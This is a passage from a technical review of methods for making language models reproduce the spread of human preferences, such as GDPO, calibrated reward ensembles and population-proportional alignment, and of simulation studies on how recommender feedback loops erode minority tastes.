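In standard training, α equals β. Preference matching uses α = 1 and β = 0. If 60% of raters prefer A and the reference model gives A 80% of the time, training with α = 1 and β = 0.1 produces a model that gives A about 63% of the time, which is much closer to 60% than the 86% in the earlier example. But the problem of counting wordings remains, and it grows as α rises above β.

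Slocum and colleagues ran their experiments on Mistral-7B, an open model. In one, they trained it on human comparisons and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step and soon produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It did best in six of the nine when compared with DPO using more careful sampling methods.

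Variety also helped with difficult arithmetic problems. With 128 attempts at each, the method solved 58% of them at least once, compared with 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO with a slightly raised temperature. DPO did slightly better on a single attempt. These results are good reasons to want a model with less concentrated outputs, but they aren't evidence of proportional representation, because no test compared the model's outputs with the share of a population that holds each preference.

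The method worked best at a setting between standard training and α = 1, the proportional setting. Slocum and colleagues suggest noise as one reason. Raters in their dataset disagreed about 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Matching the raters' vote shares reproduces such errors, while favouring the majority filters them out, as voting does. The comparisons alone don't show whether a vote reflects a mistake or an unusual taste, so anyone using a proportional method needs some other reason to treat a minority of votes as a minority taste.

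### Estimating a group's opinions first

Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) deals with wording by separating the opinion from the text that expresses it. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, have the model choose an opinion and then write a response that supports it. They call the opinion a belief, and the probability of a response is

P(response) = Σ P(belief) · P(response | belief)

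Training has a separate objective for each factor. A calibration term moves the probability of each belief towards the share of the group that holds it, and a DPO term teaches the model to prefer responses that fit the chosen belief. Each comparison applies to only one belief, so people who hold different beliefs no longer push the probability of the same response in opposite directions. If 8% of a group holds a belief, its target probability is 8%, however many ways there are to phrase it.

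Yao and colleagues used survey questions on global issues, 469 with answers from the United States, 219 from Pakistan and 162 from South Africa. GPT-3.5 turned them into short dialogues, and each country's survey results determined how often each opinion appeared as the preferred one. They tested GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and Pythia-2.8B. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between Pythia's beliefs and the survey shares, which is zero for a perfect match. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the preferred responses.

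| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO made the match much worse than simple imitation did, as expected from the p^(1/β) formula. During DPO training, the model also became steadily worse at favouring the preferred response when that response expressed the least common opinion. GDPO improved on both common and uncommon opinions. When Yao and colleagues trained with each objective separately, the calibration term improved the shares but the DPO term did not. GDPO also had the lowest distance in a second experiment with Amazon reviews of 692 films, where the belief was a rating from one to five.

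These distances apply to the belief the model announces, but its text often didn't express that belief. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found the announced belief in only 58% of Pythia's responses to the American questions. That was better than the 47% for DPO, but someone reading only the text would see a different mix of opinions from the one in the table. Yao and colleagues also show a response in which GDPO chose an opinion held by 8% of people. A single response is little evidence about proportions, since a calibrated model should choose that opinion about one time in twelve.

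GDPO requires more information than the methods that change the penalty. Developers must find the belief behind each preference in the data or infer it, and they must know how common each belief is in the group. They also need a separate model for each group. These requirements suit a survey with fixed answers better than a request for travel advice.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Most preference datasets contain only comparisons between answers, without people's beliefs or the groups they belong to. When there are two possible answers, comparisons are enough to find the share of people who prefer each one, because it equals the vote share. With three or more answers, very different populations can produce identical comparisons.

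Suppose an assistant can give a short, medium or long answer. Half the users like short answers best, then medium, then long. The other half have the opposite order. Every comparison between two lengths splits 50/50, although nobody likes medium answers best. If users instead divide equally among all six possible orders, every comparison again splits 50/50, but a third of the users like each length best.

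No amount of pairwise data can distinguish these populations, even with perfectly honest raters. A reward model fitted to the data gives all three lengths the same score, so preference matching produces each length a third of the time. This is the right split for the second population, but in the first, a third of the answers have a length that is nobody's favourite.

This happens because of how the reward model combines votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes preference training as an implicit voting rule, most notably the Borda count, which gives an option points for every option ranked below it. Medium answers do well under that rule because they are everyone's second choice. The preference-matching formula equals the share of first choices only when people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce statistical model, and the first population's rankings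 don't.

Researchers who work with comparisons alone can therefore either match the comparisons without trying to recover the population behind them, or work out which populations could have produced them and choose a cautious compromise.

### An ensemble that splits as the raters do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble, a small set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. Each model has its own consistent ranking of the possible responses. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that favour the first equals the share of annotators who favour it.

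Developers would then train a separate assistant on each reward model. They could show users several assistants' answers, let each user choose an assistant, or pick one at random according to the weights. These uses correspond roughly to Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, respectively. When the assistant is picked at random, it should almost always give the answer its own reward model scores higher. Hard optimisation, which destroys the balance in a single model, helps here because the variety comes from the choice of assistant.

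An ensemble with one reward model for every annotator would be perfectly calibrated but useless in practice. Halpern and colleagues prove that far fewer can come close. If one draws k people at random and uses their true preferences, the expected squared error is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people that is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of at most ten percentage points. Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so they build an approximate one in steps:

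1. Train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response.
2. Calculate the remaining error on every pair.
3. Train another reward model to reduce that error.
4. Adjust all the weights, and repeat from step 2.

The method works without annotators' identities, but it needs several votes on the same pair. Halpern and colleagues call the resulting vote shares soft labels. Many datasets keep only the majority's choice. A few votes also give only a rough estimate of the population's split. If the true split is 60/40 and four people vote, the squared error from sampling alone averages 0.06.

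The tests used ensembles of up to eight reward models built on Meta's Llama-3-8B, and four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

The votes in PersonalLLM are scores from other models, while the other votes came from people. On prompts held out from training, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always picks the majority choice, and the gains levelled off at around six. That single model is a weak baseline for this purpose because it is always wrong by 40 points on a 60/40 pair, whereas a single reward model whose score gaps represent probabilities could in principle match the split exactly.

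Halpern and colleagues checked that the reward models ranked responses differently from each other, but they didn't train assistants on those models. We therefore don't know how faithfully a set of finished assistants would reproduce the votes.

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching every pair also doesn't guarantee the right share of favourites. In the example with three lengths, suppose an ensemble has two reward models, one that ranks short over medium over long and one that ranks them in reverse. This ensemble is calibrated for both populations, but assistants trained on its models would never give a medium answer. That suits the first population but ignores the third of the second population whose favourite is medium.

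The paper also proves that developers can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration. Outliers are reward models whose preferences differ from the population's unusually often. Removing them is meant to keep out extreme views, but the test measures only how often preferences differ, so it could also remove a small group whose tastes are harmless but consistently unusual.

### Inferring group shares from comparisons

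Kim and colleagues take the cautious approach of defining a group as everyone who shares a first choice and aiming to give each group's favourite answer in proportion to the group's size. Picking a random person and giving that person's favourite answer would do this exactly, but it requires knowing people's first choices, and comparisons provide only an upper limit on each group's size.

Everyone whose favourite is the long answer will vote for it in every comparison, so if it gets only 20% of the votes against some alternative, at most 20% of people can have it as their favourite. The upper limit u on the share of people who favour each answer is therefore that answer's lowest vote share against any other answer. The method gives each answer a probability equal to its limit divided by the sum of all the limits.

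Suppose 50% of users rank short over medium over long answers, 30% rank medium over short over long, and 20% rank long over medium over short. Short and medium answers tie 50/50, and each beats long answers 80/20. Each answer's limit is its lowest share in any comparison, so the limits are 50%, 50% and 20%, which add up to 120%. Scaled down to 100%, they mean the model would give short answers about 42% of the time, medium answers 42% and long answers 17%. The true shares of first choices are 50%, 30% and 20%, so medium answers appear too often, but no group gets less than 83% of its share. With only two answers to choose from, the limits equal the true shares, so the model would match them exactly.

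Kim and colleagues state their goals as axioms, which are formal requirements that a voting rule must meet for every population. Their method satisfies four:

- Monotonicity: an answer's probability never falls when people rank it higher.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favours it too.
- Population-proportional alignment: each group's favourite gets at least a certain fraction of the group's share.
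- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences can gain only so much, depending on its size.

Under the last axiom, a group with 20% of the population can never push its favourite above 60%, and the limit is usually tighter. Standard RLHF without a KL penalty has no such limit and also fails the third axiom. The same is true of Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method for finding a model that no other model can beat in majority votes.

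The strength of the third guarantee depends on the population. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all cases, where M is the number of possible answers. That is two thirds for three answers and a fifth for ten. These are worst cases, and developers can calculate a better guarantee for their own data by dividing 1 by the sum of the limits.

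Kim and colleagues tested the methods on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people from the MovieLens 1M dataset. They trained each method on 100,000 comparisons drawn from these rankings and repeated the experiment 50 times. With the proportional setting, the worst-served group got about 49% of its share, while RLHF and Nash learning left at least one group with nothing. However, the win rate, the probability that people prefer the model's choice to a random film, fell from 0.78 under RLHF to 0.60. Some loss is unavoidable, because a proportional model sometimes gives an answer that most people like less. Developers can tune how much proportionality to give up for a higher win rate.

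The language experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, with DPO as the baseline. In the first experiment, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. The other two used about 52,000 general prompts. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the trained model's responses by level of expertise or by style.

| Test | Share kept by worst-served group, proportional method | The same for DPO | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, DPO |
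|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.616 | 0.857 |
| Expertise | 14.3% | 13.2% | 0.761 | 0.770 |
| Style | 50.1% | 37.9% | 0.840 | 0.848 |

The proportional method did better each time, but the gain for expertise was tiny, and in the colour test the worst-served group still lost more than 90% of its share. Kim and colleagues say that GPT-4.1's classifications add noise, and they call the results initial evidence that the method can scale. The language tests used no human preferences, so they mainly show that the algorithm moves a model in the intended direction.

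### Whether learned proportions carry over to new questions

An assistant constantly gets questions that no survey or rater has covered, so proportions are of little use if they hold only for the training questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested whether proportions carry over to new questions, using Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model. Jo trained it directly on the known shares of people who gave each answer, which avoids the problems with comparisons. The cross-entropy loss used in training is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those shares.

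The first dataset contained 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the United States. Jo used 70% of them for training and 15% for the final test. Jo measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is larger when the model puts probability on answers further along the scale from those respondents gave.

| Version of the model | Average distance from survey shares |
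|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| Original, one temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Original, best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained, on training questions | 0.12 |
| Trained, on new questions | 0.13 |

The trained model did almost as well on new questions as on those it was trained on. It also nearly matched the version that uses the best temperature for each question, even though choosing that temperature requires knowing the right answers in advance. So the learned proportions generalise within this kind of survey.

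It is less clear how much the model learned about people's opinions. Using a single temperature for all questions, which only changes the model's overall confidence, reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half of the improvement that training achieved on new questions. Part of the improvement on new questions may therefore come only from spreading probability more widely.

The same caution applies to Jo's test across topics. Training on any one of eight topics improved the match on almost every other, with the largest gains between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. This pattern suggests that the model learned real connections between opinions, but training on one topic could also improve the others if the original model was overconfident on all of them.

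Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo used 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. Training used 10% of the questions because of limited computing power. On new questions, the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the model's distribution of answers match people's, fell by 0.07 to 0.67. For about 20% of the new questions, none of the model's answers matched any that people had given, down from about 30% for the original model.

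Training on proportions also had side effects. After training on the survey questions, the model did worse in most of the subjects shown from a broad knowledge test. It did better after training on *Family Feud*, but it had learned to answer in a few words. When asked for a joke, it consistently gave the setup without a punchline, and about a third of its short stories broke off early. These problems probably come more from the short answers in the data than from proportions as such, and a larger model with more varied training might avoid them.

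### Which data the methods need

Developers who already have an ordinary preference dataset can't use all of these methods on it.

| Method | Data needed | What it tries to match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | One vote per comparison | The reward model's probability for each response |
| Soft Preference Learning | One vote per comparison | The same, with some weight on the reference model |
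| GDPO | Stated beliefs and their shares in a group | The group's mix of beliefs |
| Pairwise calibration | Several votes on each pair | The vote on each pair |
| Population-proportional alignment | Comparisons among a set of possible answers | Shares of first choices, as far as comparisons allow |
| Jo's direct training | Known answer shares for each question | Those shares |

None of these methods needs to identify individual annotators, which helps with privacy, and only GDPO needs to be told which group it is modelling. Thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side choices from a public assistant would be easier to use with the methods that need only one vote per pair of answers, because each user has a different conversation and a given pair will usually get a single vote. For the other methods, developers would have to collect repeated votes separately.

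All of these experiments cover one round of training. Each model learned from a fixed set of comparisons or survey answers that it had not influenced, and was not retrained on users' reactions. The 50 repetitions in the film experiment by Kim and colleagues each drew a fresh sample from the same rankings. In a deployed assistant, the first version's answers would influence the votes used to train the second, and the first version might also become the second's reference model.

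## The case that feedback loops erode minority tastes

Researchers who simulate many retraining rounds mostly find that recommendations concentrate on popular items and that users' records grow more alike. Both trends threaten tastes that few people share, because items with small audiences stop being shown. They also threaten a person's lesser interests when those interests are unpopular. Outsiders can rarely retrain a live system and follow its users for years, so nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, and the results depend heavily on how the simulated users choose.

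### How popularity feeds on itself

Suppose one viewer in five would enjoy each of two films on a service. By chance, the service shows the first film to 1,000 people and the second to 100. If everyone who would enjoy a film plays it, the first gets 200 plays and the second gets 20. A model trained on these plays has far more evidence for the first film, so it tends to rank that film higher and show it to even more people. The next training set is then more lopsided than the last, although the films are equally appealing.

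*Evolution of Popularity Bias* (Zhu and Zhao, 2022) separates three contributors to this process. First, some items have larger audiences to begin with. Second, models tend to rank an item with many recorded clicks above one with few, even for a user who would like both equally. Third, each model learns from clicks that earlier models helped to produce, so the error can accumulate. Only the third requires a feedback loop, so a recommender trained once on lopsided data would still favour popular items, but its bias would not grow through retraining.

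Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, describe the accumulation with a formula. Let P be the average popularity of the films in users' records, and θ the amount by which the recommended films exceed it. If the records hold D choices and users add K new ones from their recommendations, the average becomes

P_new = P + K · θ / (D + K)

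If the record starts with 1,000 choices with an average popularity of 100, the gap is 20, and each round adds 100 choices, the average rises to 101.8 after one round and 113.4 after ten. The increase per round shrinks from 1.8 to 1.0 because each batch is a smaller part of a growing record. If the developers trained only on the latest choices, the average would rise by the full 20 every round.

The formula assumes that θ stays positive, meaning that recommendations are more popular than the record in every round. It also assumes that users' picks are, on average, as popular as the lists they pick from. It therefore explains how a bias would build up, but only an experiment can show whether a given recommender has one.

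### Twenty rounds of film recommendations

Mansoury and colleagues ran such an experiment on MovieLens 1M, which contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. They compared three recommenders. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) is a form of matrix factorisation that learns to rank films a user has chosen above others. The second recommender relies on the ratings of the 50 most similar users, and the third recommends the most popular films that the user hasn't seen. Each of the 20 rounds had four steps:

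1. Train the recommender on 80% of the current ratings.
2. Give every user a list of recommendations.
3. Select from the list at random, with a probability that falls exponentially from the top of the list to the bottom.
4. Estimate the rating the user would give, and add the film to the user's record if it isn't already there.

The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three recommenders. Coverage, the percentage of the catalogue that appears on at least one user's list, fell. BPR started with relatively high coverage and lost the most. Users' genre shares also moved steadily away from their starting values, as measured by KL divergence, so the records became a worse guide to each person's original mix of interests.

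The recorded genre shares of the dataset's 1,709 women drifted significantly further from their starting point than men's did. Women's shares also moved closer to the initial average for all users, while men's moved slightly away from it, and the difference between the two groups shrank sharply. Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to men's ratings, which made up about three quarters of the data and so had more influence on which films the system recommended to everyone.

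Part of the difference may come from the length of the records. The women had rated 144 films each on average and the men 174. If every record gains 20 films, the new ones make up 12% of the average woman's record but 10% of the average man's, so the same recommendations would shift women's shares more. The men's larger share of the data can explain why women's shares moved towards the average, which record length can't.

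Mansoury and colleagues caution that the system's representation of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. In step 3 of their simulation, the choice of film depends only on its rank, so a simulated user who has never watched a horror film is as likely as a horror fan to pick one from the top of the list. Real people can skip a recommendation, so the simulation probably overstates how fast their records would drift. But drift in the record is harmful even if tastes stay the same, because the next model learns only from the record, and calibration usually tries to match recommendations to it.

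### Simulated users with tastes of their own

An earlier simulation, in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), gives users fixed preferences that influence what they choose. Each community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive at every step. Each item has a true value to each user, who knows about 98% of that value in advance. The user multiplies the known value by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place on the list, and picks the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place must therefore have about 6.3 times the known value of the top item to be chosen over it.

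Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ranking items: by popularity, by their attributes, by the choices of a user's social contacts, by matrix factorisation, at random, and by an ideal recommender with access to every true value. They simulated each in two ways. In the first, users saw only new items for 50 steps, the system trained once, and the simulation ran for 50 more. In the second, the system trained after ten steps and again at each of the remaining 90.

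To measure how alike people's choices became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated their Jaccard index, the number of items both chose divided by the number either chose. Two people who each chose ten items, with five in common, have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes ought to overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same pairs had under the ideal recommender.

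When the systems were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated training, every system except the random one pushed the overlap above the ideal, and it kept growing with more rounds. Users paired at random also became more alike, and the popularity ranking had the largest effect.

The extra similarity brought no matching gain in utility, the value users got from the items they chose. The users whose utility fell furthest below the ideal were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these users' preferences poorly, which would make them a minority in the population sense. But the loss is measured against a perfect recommender, which no service has, and the link between similarity and low utility is a correlation across users, so the simulation doesn't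 show that these people would have done better without recommendations.

Growing similarity between users and growing concentration on fewer items are also separate effects. Matrix factorisation and ranking by attributes made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items. A service that tracks only one effect could miss a change in the other.

*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a toolkit for such simulations, reports a replication with 400 trials per recommender for each kind of training, compared with ten in the original. Repeated training again made users' choices much more alike than a single training did. But the original description left some details open, such as whether a new item could reappear after its first step. The team tried many interpretations and chose the one whose results most resembled the original, so the agreement is weaker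 evidence than the number of trials suggests.

An extension of the replication added creators who adjust their work to what users chose in the previous step. Each creator's output narrowed over time under every recommender, including one that recommended at random. A simulated market can therefore lose variety because people react to each other, even without a biased recommender.

### Comparing a closed loop with an open one

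Zhu and Zhao tried to isolate the effect of the feedback loop itself. They took 1,000 users from MovieLens 1M and used a model to fill in the missing preferences, so they knew which users would like each film. On each visit, a simulated user received 20 recommendations and clicked the films they both looked at and liked. The system retrained after every 50 visits, or 800 times over 40,000 visits.

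Their measure compares the fraction of their potential audience that popular and unpopular films have reached. It is zero when the fractions are equal and positive when popular films reach a larger fraction. If a film with 500 potential fans has 250 clicks and a film with 20 has ten, both have reached half their audience, so the recommender has no popularity bias even though one film has 25 times as many clicks. This deals with the problem of natural bias, since a film isn't penalised for pleasing more people.

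Under matrix factorisation, the bias rose rapidly and stayed nearly as high as under a system that ranks films only by past clicks. Random recommendations produced almost no bias. After enough visits, users whose films were ranked by past clicks had clicked fewer films in total than users who got random lists.

Zhu and Zhao then broke the loop by training the model only on clicks from separate, random recommendations. The bias still rose, but much more slowly. This experiment comes closest of any in this line of work to showing that the loop itself adds to the bias of a single model. However, the random recommendations supplied much less training data. In another of their tests, bias first rose and then fell as the data became denser, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference between the two systems.

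### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

The most recent of these simulations, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), also compares the most recommenders, with eight. It used records of what people bought or played instead of ratings. After filtering, the Amazon data covered 1,021 users and 1,448 items, and the data from the music service Last.fm covered 366 users and 9,254 artists. The simulation covered two years, and the recommenders were retrained every month. Each day, every user made as many choices as that person had made in the real data.

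The adoption rate is the probability that a user chooses from the recommender's list of 20 items rather than independently. Barlacchi and colleagues tested rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100% and repeated every combination five times.

They wanted to examine the diversity paradox, the finding in some earlier studies that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied. For example, if ten people who each bought a different product all add the same bestseller, each basket becomes more varied, but total sales become more concentrated.

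Their main measure is the Gini index, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. They calculated it for total consumption and separately for each person's history.

| Change | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption, as adoption rises | More concentrated in general; from 0.71 to 0.95 under one recommender | Small changes, often with a peak at middling rates |
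| One person's consumption, as adoption rises | Small changes, in several cases towards more variety | Much more varied |
| Overlap between users, as adoption rises | More than doubles under three recommenders | Rises by 15% at most |
| One person's consumption, as months pass | Less varied at every adoption rate | Less varied at every adoption rate |

The jump from 0.71 to 0.95 occurred with SpectralCF, a recommender that looks for broad patterns in the network of users and items. When adoption rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, increased by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. A simpler method, ItemKNN, recommends items that often occur with those a person already has. It directed more purchases to less popular items on Amazon, and on Last.fm it also brought niche artists new listeners.

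The comparison with zero adoption makes the Amazon result fairly strong evidence that some recommenders concentrate demand, at least among these simulated shoppers, but it is weaker evidence that retraining does so. The three recommenders that concentrated demand most were already very narrow in the accuracy test before the simulation began. SpectralCF's recommendations included less than 2% of the Amazon items, BPR's about 7% and DCN-V2's about 4%, while the other five recommenders ranged from 39% to 71%. Two years of following a narrow recommender would concentrate purchases even if it never retrained, and the study has no version without retraining for comparison. On Last.fm, where SpectralCF's initial recommendations covered 57% of the items, its effect was mild.

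### Narrowing at zero adoption

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the diversity paradox comes largely from comparing adoption rates at a single point in time. At the end of the simulation, individual consumption is more varied at higher adoption rates, but it becomes less varied month by month at every rate. They interpret this decline as the feedback loop gradually narrowing what people consume.

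However, individual variety also fell at zero adoption, where nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused that decline. The curves for the other adoption rates rose in much the same way, and the main effect of stronger adoption was to start them from a more varied level.

One possible cause is how the simulated users choose on their own. They draw 40% of their candidate items from those currently popular with everyone, 40% from their own most frequent past choices, and 20% at random from items they have never tried. The appeal of each candidate then depends on its popularity, a small bonus for rare items, and chance. The formula has no term for how much a particular person likes a particular item, so personal taste enters only through the list of candidates. Popularity also counts for more with users whose past consumption is more concentrated. These users have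 their own feedback loop, in which a narrow history leads to more popular choices, which can narrow the history further.

The measure itself is another possible cause. Someone who buys coffee four times and tries one new product each month has counts of 4 and 1 after the first month, for a Gini index of 0.30. After a year, the counts are 48 for coffee and 1 for each of twelve other products, and the index is 0.72. The index rises even though the person's habits haven't changed, because it covers the whole history and includes only items that the person has consumed at least once. It can even make exploration look like narrowing. A history of two products bought five times each scores 0, and buying a third product once raises the score to 0.24.

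The simulated users' habits can't explain the decline at full adoption, where they never choose independently, and the recommender can't explain the decline at zero adoption. Variety was measured cumulatively in both cases, which probably accounts for a good part of the decline at every adoption rate, but the study doesn't show exactly how much each cause contributed. Calculating variety separately for each month and subtracting the change at zero adoption would give a better estimate of the recommender's effect.

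The measure also makes the Last.fm result less encouraging. Under SpectralCF, each person's listening looked more varied as adoption rose, but artists gained almost no new listeners. People were spreading their listening more evenly over artists they already knew. That could serve a person's lesser interests better, since it gives more weight to music they like but seldom play, but it doesn't help artists whose potential listeners haven't found them.

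### Calibrated popularity

If popularity bias drives the erosion, one remedy is to calibrate for popularity directly. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2021) divides a catalogue into three groups by popularity. The head contains the most popular items, which receive about 20% of all ratings. The tail contains the least popular items, which also receive about 20%, and the middle group receives the remaining 60%. In MovieLens 1M, 111 films, less than 3% of the catalogue, account for more than 20% of the ratings.

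People differ in how much they like hits, and ordinary recommenders handle this poorly. One common form of collaborative filtering recommended only popular films, even to the third of users least interested in them. These users are a numerical minority on any given film, though they may well have little in common.

Calibrated popularity is Steck's re-ranking method with the three popularity groups in place of genres. A user whose history is 30% head, 20% middle and 50% tail should get a list with the same shares. The method measures the difference between the shares in the history and the list with Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of KL divergence. In the table, deviation is that divergence averaged over users, and precision is the share of recommended items that appear in the users' held-out data.

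| Data and system | Deviation from users' popularity shares | Precision | Share of catalogue recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, original lists | 0.368 | 0.327 | 19% |
| MovieLens, calibrated popularity | 0.152 | 0.289 | 28% |
| Last.fm, original lists | 0.466 | 0.076 | 14% |
| Last.fm, calibrated popularity | 0.246 | 0.071 | 20% |

Calibrated popularity cut deviation by more than half on MovieLens but lowered precision by about 12%. A rival method that aims to spread recommendations over the catalogue covered 52% of the films, but its deviation was 0.302, twice as high. It reached this coverage by recommending many films only a few times, without matching them to the users who like less popular films.

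The formula from Mansoury and colleagues suggests why this could slow the loop. If the recommended films are as popular, on average, as those in the record, θ is zero and that average does not change. The match is only approximate, because a list can contain the right share of tail films and still over-represent the best known of them.

Calibrating to a record that keeps updating also doesn't correct past errors. Suppose a user has 70 romances and 30 action films on record and makes ten more choices. If seven are romances and three are action films, the action share stays at 30%. If the recommender has run out of good action films and the user picks only two, the share falls to 29.1%, which becomes the next target. The share doesn't recover unless an error in the other direction restores it.

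Equally popular items can also differ in content. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that a documentary and a film noir may be equally obscure, yet a person may love one and dislike the other. Popularity calibration could therefore fill the places for less popular films on a documentary fan's list with film noir. They suggest combining it with genre calibration, but they tested only the popularity version, in a single round, and left the effects over time to future work.

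### Corrections tested inside the loop

In 2020, Mansoury and colleagues only hypothesized that methods for reducing popularity bias in each round would also slow its growth. Zhu and Zhao later tested this in their simulation. Their correction divides a film's predicted score by its number of clicks raised to a power α. With α = 0.1, a film with ten times as many clicks as another needs a predicted score 26% higher to rank equally.

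With a fixed α, the bias stayed below that of the uncorrected system but kept rising. When α started at zero and increased over time, the bias grew at first, then fell below its level under the fixed α. Zhu and Zhao explain that the training data became denser and more lopsided as the simulation went on, so the same correction achieved less and less. A one-round test of the fixed α would not have shown this weakening effect.

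They also developed a correction that uses the recommendations users ignored. Suppose the model estimates a 50% chance that someone likes a film, and shows it in third place, where users look half the time. If the user doesn't click, the estimate drops to 33%. Popular films that the system has been showing to the wrong people gradually lose their places. The bias again rose and then fell, and users clicked on more films than they did with no correction. Combining this method with the growing α reduced the bias further and produced significantly more clicks than the growing α alone.

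This supports the hypothesis from Mansoury and colleagues, provided the correction keeps up with the data. Steck's λ is also a fixed weight, so genre calibration might weaken over time in the same way. But the calibration penalty grows as a list departs further from its target, which could make it more robust. Zhu and Zhao's correction treats every user alike and has no individual target, so we can't tell from their results which effect would be stronger.

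*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) comes closer to tracking shares. It simulates a system that recommends papers to cite and retrains on what its users do with the recommendations. Without correction, the share of recommended papers from outside the user's own field fell with each round in both fields examined. That share stayed stable when the system corrected for how likely a user was to have seen each paper. The correction keeps the system from treating a paper as irrelevant merely because few people came across it.

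On real citation data, the same correction slightly raised the share of true citations found in the top 100, from 24.4% to 25.0%, but worsened their average rank. Chaney and colleagues also tried reweighting the training data in their simulation and found that this could both raise utility and reduce similarity between users, though they describe the work as a preliminary exploration. Both results suggest that some of the erosion comes from treating choices made under a recommender's influence as free choices. A stable share also may not be proportional, since the citation system had no target for how many papers should come from each field.

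Re-ranking, the usual way to calibrate, has had fewer tests of this kind. Ferraro, Jannach and Serra (2020), in *Exploring Longitudinal Effects of Session-based Recommendations*, simulated music recommendations with repeated retraining and found that all the types of algorithm they examined could concentrate recommendations over time. They then added re-ranking to the simulation, but they used it to avoid recommending the same tracks too often rather than to match anyone's interest distribution.

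Few studies test corrections for feedback loops while updating the model. For their systematic review, *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that did so, either in a simulation or on live users. Only three of the 24 tested corrections that re-rank or otherwise change a system's output after training. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as click rates, and not fairness. The review also cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies of popularity bias used offline tests without updating the model. Tests without updates can mislead because, according to Stoecker and colleagues, some corrections that work at first fail after many simulated rounds.

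None of the 24 studies appears to calibrate recommendations to each user's genre shares and then check whether those shares survive retraining. The closest is the live test in Corrêa da Silva and Jannach's survey, in which calibrated popularity reduced popularity bias without lowering the click rate. It ran for almost four months on the film platform of the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2. But the test didn't track genres, so its main result couldn't show whether a viewer's documentaries had been replaced by equally obscure films of another kind.

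## The case against proportion as the goal

A proportion could be the wrong one to preserve even if it stayed the same through every round of retraining. A person's history may be a poor guide to what they would enjoy next, and the spread of opinion in a population may be a poor guide to what an assistant should tell one user. Critics have raised four objections along these lines. Each has a reply, but some replies involve abandoning proportion in favour of another goal.

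### Matching the past can confine people to it

If someone has never watched a documentary, the target share for documentaries is zero, and a perfectly calibrated system will never find out whether they would like one. Steck concedes that calibrated lists can keep users in a filter bubble, a narrow selection that reflects only their past interests. The remedy in the same paper is to mix the person's own shares with a prior, p₀, which gives every genre some weight:

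p̄(g|u) = β · p₀(g) + (1 − β) · p(g|u)

The re-ranking method then uses p̄ instead of p as its target. Suppose a service has five genres, the prior gives each of them 20%, and β is 0.2. For the user with 70% romance and 30% action, the new target is 60% romance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), 28% action and 4% each for comedy, documentary and horror. A list of 25 would have fifteen romances, seven action films and one film from each new genre. On a list of ten, each new genre's share would be less than half a place, so it might not appear.

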